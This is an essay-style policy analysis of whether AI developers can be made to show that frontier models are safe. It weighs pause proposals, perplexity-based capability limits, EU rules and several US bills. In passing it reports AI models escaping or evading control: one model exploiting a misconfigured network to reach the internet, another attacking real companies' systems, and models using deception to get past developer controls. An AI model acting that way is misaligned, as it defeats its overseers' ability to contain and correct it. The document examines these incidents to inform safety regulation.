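Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks a company should not release an AI system unless it can show that the system will stay within basic limits, such as not copying itself without permission and not helping terrorists build biological weapons. He rejects the idea that developers should be exempt because they do not know how to show this, since a regulator would not license a nuclear plant whose builder had found the safety analysis too difficult.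 In his view, the developers' ignorance makes the case for the rule stronger.

Russell described the 2025 statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but as a requirement for adequate safety measures. He also distinguishes between making AI safe and making safe AI. The first means building a powerful system and then trying to fix its behaviour. The second is the approach of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which he co-wrote. On this view, the feasibility objection's second premise is true only of models built the way they are now. A halt would push companies towards designs they can vouch for, although no such design yet matches a frontier model.

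Russell's argument does not refute the feasibility objection. It accepts that the duty might stop development and denies that this is a reason to drop the duty. That is persuasive if the possible harm is enormous and the alternative is to proceed without knowing the risk. But a defender still has to show that a halt would make the eventual outcome better. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p if developers go ahead now and q if they halt first. If a catastrophe would cost L and the delay would cost D in lost benefits, the halt is worthwhile when

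(p − q) × L > D

If the delay does 1% as much harm as the catastrophe would, a halt is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Lowering the risk from 10% to 8% would be enough, but lowering it from 10% to 9.5% would not, even though a 10% chance of catastrophe is appalling. Much of the dispute about a halt is therefore about whether people would use the time well enough to make the risk much smaller.

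### A limit that rises with the safeguards

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a halt in stages. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say it is imperative both to keep building smarter AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

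Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that did not.

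For measuring capability they suggest perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. After pretraining, the first stage of training, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, and

perplexity = e^loss

If a model assigns every correct fragment a probability of 1/8, its loss is ln 8, or about 2.08, and its perplexity is 8, the same as for a guess among eight equally likely fragments. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

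Pachocki wanted perplexity to inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own figures even though this helped competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage and thought perplexity was a good candidate for one measure of progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. But *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) sets out three drawbacks he sees in using loss as a limit.

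Loss does not reflect what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which they are rewarded for doing well at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

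Developers could also make their loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, a developer could train a model to put half its probability on a meaningless symbol that never appears in real text. This would halve the probability of every correct fragment and double the model's perplexity. Anyone could then recover the original model by setting the software to ignore the symbol.

Third, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Limiting only one stage of training could therefore make models less safe.

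Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The computing power used in training would be a poor substitute for these measures. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

These are good objections to the proposed trigger for a halt, but they don't address what a developer would have to show before resuming. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that progress in monitoring AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of a model's performance. Under the OpenAI proposal, monitoring would need more attention than performance, since a developer could pass a threshold only by showing that its safeguards were good enough.

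### Who decides that the halt is over

The most obvious weakness of these proposals is that nobody has agreed on a test for ending the halt. Designing one may be getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. In November, Lorica asked who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough, and doubted that a company's own assessment would be sufficient.

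Supporters can reply that the test does not have to exist when the halt begins. The 2023 letter called for developers and outside experts to write it during the pause, and the Sanders and Casar bill would assign that work to a regulator. This is reasonable if someone has the power and the incentive to finish the test. California could only wait, and an AI regulator that nobody blamed for delay might never declare a test good enough.

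OpenAI's experience shows that a halt can have a clear end if it responds to a known fault. In September one of the company's models exploited a badly configured network and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account, while it strengthened its safeguards. The company knew which barrier had failed and could test the replacement.

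A milestone for monitoring could be nearly as concrete. Suppose independent testers planted a hidden flaw in 60 models, mixed them with normal ones and asked a developer to find them. By the rule of three, a developer that found all 60 could claim with 95% confidence that it would miss no more than about 5% of flaws of that kind. Regulators could accept this evidence for models up to the next capability threshold, then require a harder test. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but regulators could at least state in advance what would end the halt.

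In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a concrete number is harder to game than a requirement to write a viable safety case. They would still want competent auditors to read a company's training methods and data, and a reasonable third party to judge compliance. They support a limit on perplexity despite its faults because developers could amend an imperfect standard once it was in place.

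### Safety research during a halt

A halt could also stop the research needed to end it. Some failures appear only in capable models. For example, a model that became unreliable after a few minutes could not have carried out Claude Mythos 5's long attacks on real systems. If researchers can't study more capable models, they may spend the halt solving the problems of older ones.

However, most proposals would leave existing models available, and researchers still have much to learn from them. Nobody can yet reliably find hidden aims in today's models, so a lack of more capable ones is not the immediate obstacle. OpenAI's staged limits would also let researchers study models just below each threshold.

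Another answer is to restrict only some of what AI companies do. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Companies could use the rest for safety work or for serving customers. When a project is hard to classify, Westover and Sheffield would rather wrongly restrict it than allow work that speeds up AI progress, since companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their projects as safety research. They accept that regulators could drop part of the exemption for safety work if the distinction proves too hard to enforce.

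This answer is convincing for a halt of a year or two but less so for one that lasts decades, because researchers would eventually need evidence about the kind of system they were trying to make safe. The summary of the Sanders and Casar bill contains no exemption for research, which is a serious omission if the pause is meant to produce better methods.

### Developers who carry on

A halt in one country does not bind developers in another. American farmers kept planting modified crops throughout Europe's moratorium, and California's utilities own part of a nuclear plant in Arizona. Europe could still keep unapproved crops out of its shops. A country could similarly bar foreign companies from selling their AI models there, but that would not protect it from a cyberattack or an escaped model.

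Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements, coordinate with its allies and use export controls to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere. Altman and Brockman call for shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind. All four accept that a halt by one company or country may not be enough. Neither approach guarantees that others will agree, but a government can make a more credible offer if it has already stopped its own companies.

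Rivals could also catch up by stealing work from companies that had stopped. Larsen and colleagues warn that if a halt limits only the models companies train, the companies' researchers will keep finding better training methods and stockpile them. Somebody could leak or steal those methods, or the companies could use them all at once when the halt ended.

Suppose developers normally make one month's worth of progress each month. They stop training for a year, but their researchers keep discovering improvements at half the usual speed. When training resumes, the developers have six months' worth of unused progress. If they apply all of it in the first month, along with that month's ordinary work, models will advance seven months' worth in one month. The halt will have delayed progress by six months, but it will also have led to a sudden jump.

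Larsen and colleagues think such a jump makes the halt harmful only if the damage from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. To reduce the problem, they would also limit research into new training methods. Regulators could also raise the limit gradually, as Altman and Brockman suggest, so that companies could not use everything at once.

### Whether supporters should call it a ban

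The LessWrong commenter who first raised the feasibility objection thought that people who wanted a ban should say so. California's utilities made a similar complaint in court, arguing that the waste law's stated economic purpose hid a fear of nuclear accidents. They had some grounds for suspicion, because legislators passed the law as a milder alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have restricted both existing and new plants on safety grounds. Voters rejected that measure by about two to one in June 1976. The Supreme Court declined to search for the legislature's true motive because legislators often vote for the same law for different reasons.

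Voters have more reason than judges to care about motive, because someone who supports a safety test and gets a permanent ban has not had a fair chance to object to the ban. But many advocates of halting AI argue for it openly. The 2025 statement calls for a "prohibition", and Sanders and Casar put the word "ban" in their bill's title. The Office of Senator Sanders also openly gives its reason for wanting a law, which is that no company has taken meaningful steps to back up its promises, including the one that Anthropic made in 2023 and has since abandoned.

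The charge is stronger against supporters who describe their proposal as an ordinary safety standard. Russell can fairly deny that he wants a ban if he would let development resume once a developer met the standard. But if he expects that to take many years, people deciding whether to support the proposal should know. They can then compare it with the bills described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which would let a regulator block dangerous releases without a general halt.

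Downes (2026) raises the opposite suspicion in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI could answer by naming the first threshold and the evidence it would need before crossing it.

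## What European and American rules ask developers to show in 2026

Most governments that regulate frontier AI have written rules for it instead of halting it, so they have had to decide what a developer must show, for which harms and how convincingly. By December 2026, the European Union had rules in force and three American states had enacted laws. The US government was reviewing models under terms it had not published, and Congress was considering several competing bills. These rules and bills differ most in what happens when a model's tests are inconclusive.

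### Europe's acceptance duty

The European Union already has something close to an affirmative safety duty. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Systemic risks are, roughly, those that come with high capability and could seriously affect the public across the EU. The Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to comply, but developers that do not sign it have to show compliance some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

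Under that chapter, a signatory can go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable. It must look for other risks as well as the four it always has to consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. If it cannot determine that a risk is acceptable, it has to withhold or restrict the model, or add protections and assess the risk again.

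Read literally, this duty should stop any developer that cannot show its model is safe. Yet the signatories have kept releasing models, and the reason lies in how they decide what is acceptable:

1. The developer writes a framework that divides each risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
2. It explains why its way of using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.
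3. It tests the model and leaves a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests and protections.
4. It compares the results with its tiers, decides whether to go ahead, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission.

The Code sets no maximum probability of harm, so a developer can build its case around the evidence it has. Google's critical capability levels and Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons both work much like the Code's tiers. Once Anthropic's models reached its lower threshold, the company relied on filters at that level and argued only that the models had not reached the higher one. That argument may be sound, but a developer can repeat it indefinitely by adding a higher tier whenever a model reaches the current one.

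Developers' freedom to define "acceptable" risk matters most for loss of control, where the tests are weakest. The Code does not limit acceptable risks to very low ones, so a framework can accept low risks. Such a framework would allow a release like that of Claude Mythos 5.1, whose misalignment risk Anthropic no longer rated as very low.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these developers. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore make the Code much stricter without changing its wording, by rejecting developers' reasons for calling a risk acceptable. American drug officials had a similar choice under the vague law of 1938, and mostly accepted what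 companies sent them.

Four months of enforcement is too little to show which approach the Commission will take. The most prominent delay of the year was Anthropic's postponement of its next training run in November. The company says this was voluntary, so it does not show that the Code can stop a developer that wants to continue.

### California's move from assurance to disclosure

California came close to imposing a stronger duty in 2024. The first version of a bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to determine whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model would have a hazardous capability. A later version would have required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, from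 causes such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In August, after Anthropic and others had asked for changes, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released the following year, shows how much the change of wording mattered. Anthropic could not rule out that the model could significantly help novices make biological weapons, so it could not have given reasonable assurance by arguing that the model lacked that ability. It would have had to show that its new filters justified confidence. Applying the filters as a precaution would probably have met a standard of reasonable care, even if nobody knew how well they worked.

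The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be as dangerous. He did not say that developers would be unable to comply. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic support his point about the bill's narrow coverage, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

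A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but drops the duty of care. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a company that follows its framework can release a model without showing that the risk is low.

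A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from giving up its 2023 promise to pause. The law's main advantage is that companies can now face legal consequences for false or broken promises.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes New York and Illinois as following an approach similar to California's, with all three states' laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements its law, SB 53, will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so the state may have trouble finding out whether a company is doing what its framework describes.

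### A federal review that is voluntary on paper

The Trump administration began 2026 opposed to most AI regulation. In May, however, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. President Trump cancelled one draft order that month, then signed another on 2 June.

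*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order printed in the Federal Register, directed agencies to develop a classified way of testing how well models carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. These provisions explicitly do not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

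The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details and that participation would be voluntary. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

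On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented both as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, is carrying out the accord with six developers. The government may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

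Despite the official wording, some observers think developers now need permission. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system that leaves unclear which models are covered. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A voluntary review can work like a requirement if companies are afraid to ignore it. That fear is plausible, since Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that a capricious executive branch has targeted Anthropic.

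If developers do need government approval, they have been getting it. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public in November. This counts against the claim that any government approval requirement would halt AI releases. But it is weak evidence about an affirmative safety duty, because developers may have shown that their models were safe, or officials may have required very little. Nobody outside the review can tell which, or whether officials have ever refused a model.

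The June order is some evidence for the second explanation. It requires the developer to provide access and the government to do the testing, so the developer does not have to argue that the model is safe. The order's benchmark covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons or misalignment. Thirty days may be enough to find out whether a model can break into test systems, but it is too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues.

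The reviewers' independence is also in doubt. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. An official with few staff and no published standard can hold up a model for bad reasons.

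The review is still changing. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. How much those auditors can establish will depend on their access, as METR's reviews of Anthropic showed.

OpenAI had proposed a more formal arrangement in June. Under its blueprint, Congress would adopt the main state laws as a national standard, stop states from making their own, and strengthen the federal testing centre, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

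### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is unusual in defining how much risk would be acceptable. It would require developers to reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk, considering the likelihood and size of each.

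The natural way to make this comparison is to multiply the chance of a catastrophe, p, by the loss it would cause, L. The risk is then acceptable if the anticipated benefits, B, satisfy

B > p × L

If a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the developer would have to show that the chance of catastrophe was below 1 in 500. Present methods cannot reliably distinguish a loss-of-control risk of 1 in 500 from one several times larger, and Anthropic's ratings in words face the same problem.

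The rule also permits more risk from more useful models. If the benefits were ten times as great, the acceptable chance of the same catastrophe would rise to 1 in 50. For a disaster at the bill's minimum of $1 billion, the $20 billion model would pass even if the disaster were certain. A regulator could avoid these results by giving extra weight to deaths or irreversible losses, but the definition does not require this.

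The harms in the bill resemble California's. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, when a model helps with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. It excludes harm from information that people can easily get from "a source other than a foundation model". This is a sensible form of marginal risk, because it prevents two developers from each excusing their own model by pointing to the other's. But another clause covers only weapons assistance that is "not publicly available", so a developer might still argue that a competitor's model had already made the assistance public.

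Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures were good enough. Before licensing a verifier, a Commerce Department official would have to find every element of its plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level of safety. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fall short.

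This moves the feasibility problem from the developer to the verifier. No developer could honestly write a plan that ensured a model had no hidden dangerous aims, so a verifier who took the word "ensure" literally would license nobody. A less strict verifier could accept a plan that used the best available tests, but approval would then mean that the developer had followed good practice, not that the risk was acceptable.

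The July bill also repeats a weakness of SB 1047 and SB 53 by covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times Europe's threshold. The official in charge could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it.

The bill is stronger on finding out what has gone wrong. The July text added a category, missing from the June draft, for models that use deception to get around their developers' controls, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the bill shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and that most kinds of reportable incident need not involve harm. The post's main reservation is that the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events. A reporting deadline also helps only if the company notices the incident, and Anthropic took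 seven months to find the one from January 2026.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place, but still has no binding federal safety standards.

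### Government testers and compulsory approval

Pressure for binding standards grew after the summer's AI incidents. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that the government should set safety standards because companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust. They also called for mandatory independent audits, including of models that companies use only internally.

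Senators were discussing a bill with a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says the government could also block some releases, and a company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests. The duty of care resembles the final version of SB 1047 and applies to the developer's conduct, whereas the government could block a release because of the model itself, even if the developer had taken every sensible precaution.

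The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gained capability and require a minimum of human oversight, which would let it forbid fully automated AI research.

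Evaluators inside the company would solve two practical problems with an affirmative safety duty, because they would have much of the access that outsiders lack and could examine a model before it could cause harm in the laboratory. Maloy says developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Doing that safety work is feasible, but it is a lower bar than showing that a model is safe, and the government would have to decide which to require when it wrote the standards.

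The regulator would have some time to decide, because most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The carmakers had more than three years to prepare for the 1970 exhaust limits, but they knew from the start what they would have to measure.

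Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a package he described as "commonsense regulations". It would create a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organisations do the testing. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but MONITOR is closer to an affirmative safety duty. It would keep a model off the market until someone decides to allow it, as has been the rule for American drugs since 1962, whereas SAFE would require the Secretary to decide to block a model.

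### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

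The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

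Critics said Anthropic's draft left the government to prove danger, when the developer should have to show safety. Suppose tests show that one of ten models is clearly dangerous and two are clearly safe, but are inconclusive for the other seven. A rule requiring proof of safety would allow the release of two models. Anthropic's draft would allow nine, and might allow the tenth if the danger was not imminent.

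The incidents of 2026 show how high that bar would be. Claude Mythos 5's attack on real companies' systems was a serious failure, but the damage was far below $1 billion. To block the model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that an incident many times larger was about to happen. The department's best evidence would have been in Anthropic's records. In the exhaust case, the D.C. Circuit put the initial burden of proof on carmakers because they had the test data, whereas Anthropic's draft would put it on the government.

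The draft requires outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But evaluators could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department could not set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also stop other agencies and state authorities from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

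Parts of the draft are reasonable. Hashim praises its provisions on company security, escapes from containment and automated AI research. A judge who examines the evidence independently would also protect developers from political favouritism. A power to stop a company's main product is easy to abuse, and the federal review has shown how secretive such a power can become. But a law could provide the same protection by letting a developer appeal against a refusal while keeping the model off the market until the court rules. The court would still check the government's reasoning, but delay would no longer favour release.

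Within days, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints, according to Hashim. This only partly answered the main charge, which was about who has to prove what. Six weeks later Amodei called for rules that would block models above certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match, though the leaked draft contained no such rule.

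### Which of these duties developers can meet

| Text | What the developer must show or do | Who judges | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | That systemic risks are acceptable by criteria it wrote and justified | The developer, then the Commission | The developer should hold the model back, but its own criteria decide |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | That it took reasonable care to prevent critical harms | California's attorney general and courts | Release possible with sensible precautions |
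| SB 53 | That it follows its published framework | California's attorney general | Release allowed |
| Federal review | Give access for testing, on unpublished terms | The White House and federal agencies | Not public |
| SAFE AI Act draft | That the model meets government standards | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | Depends on the standards |
| MONITOR Act | Enough to win approval | A federal regulator, with independent testers | No release |
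| FRONTIER Act | That benefits outweigh catastrophic risk (July text) | Licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Release unless the government blocks it (revised version) |
| Anthropic's draft | Undergo outside evaluation | A federal court | Release allowed |

Developers can already comply with SB 53, the June order's request for access and Anthropic's draft, because none of these requires them to show that a model is safe. They can also meet a duty of reasonable care, though it requires more of them. A court could find that a company had ignored an obvious danger or skipped a test its competitors routinely ran, even if no test could have established how dangerous the model was.

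The SAFE AI Act could be feasible for biological weapons and cyberattacks if the government chose its standards carefully. It might require that novices using a model succeed in the laboratory less than three times as often as novices without it, or that a red team of a stated size fail to get past the filters within a stated time. Some models would fail these tests. For loss of control, the government could require monitoring, secure test environments and complete records, but it could not set a usable pass mark for the absence of hidden aims, because no one knows how to check for it.

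The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks cannot be calculated, because nobody can supply a credible value for p. If officials treated it as a matter of judgement, a developer could satisfy it with a well-argued report. The European duty already works much like this. Signatories can meet it because they help define it, and it will become harder to meet if the Commission starts to disagree with them.

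The feasibility objection matters most for MONITOR, because under it developers could not release a model without approval. If the regulator required only reasonable care and passing good tests for misuse, releases would continue at a slower pace. If it also required reasonable assurance that a model had no dangerous aims, the licensing system would become a moratorium on frontier models, because no developer can honestly give that assurance for one today.
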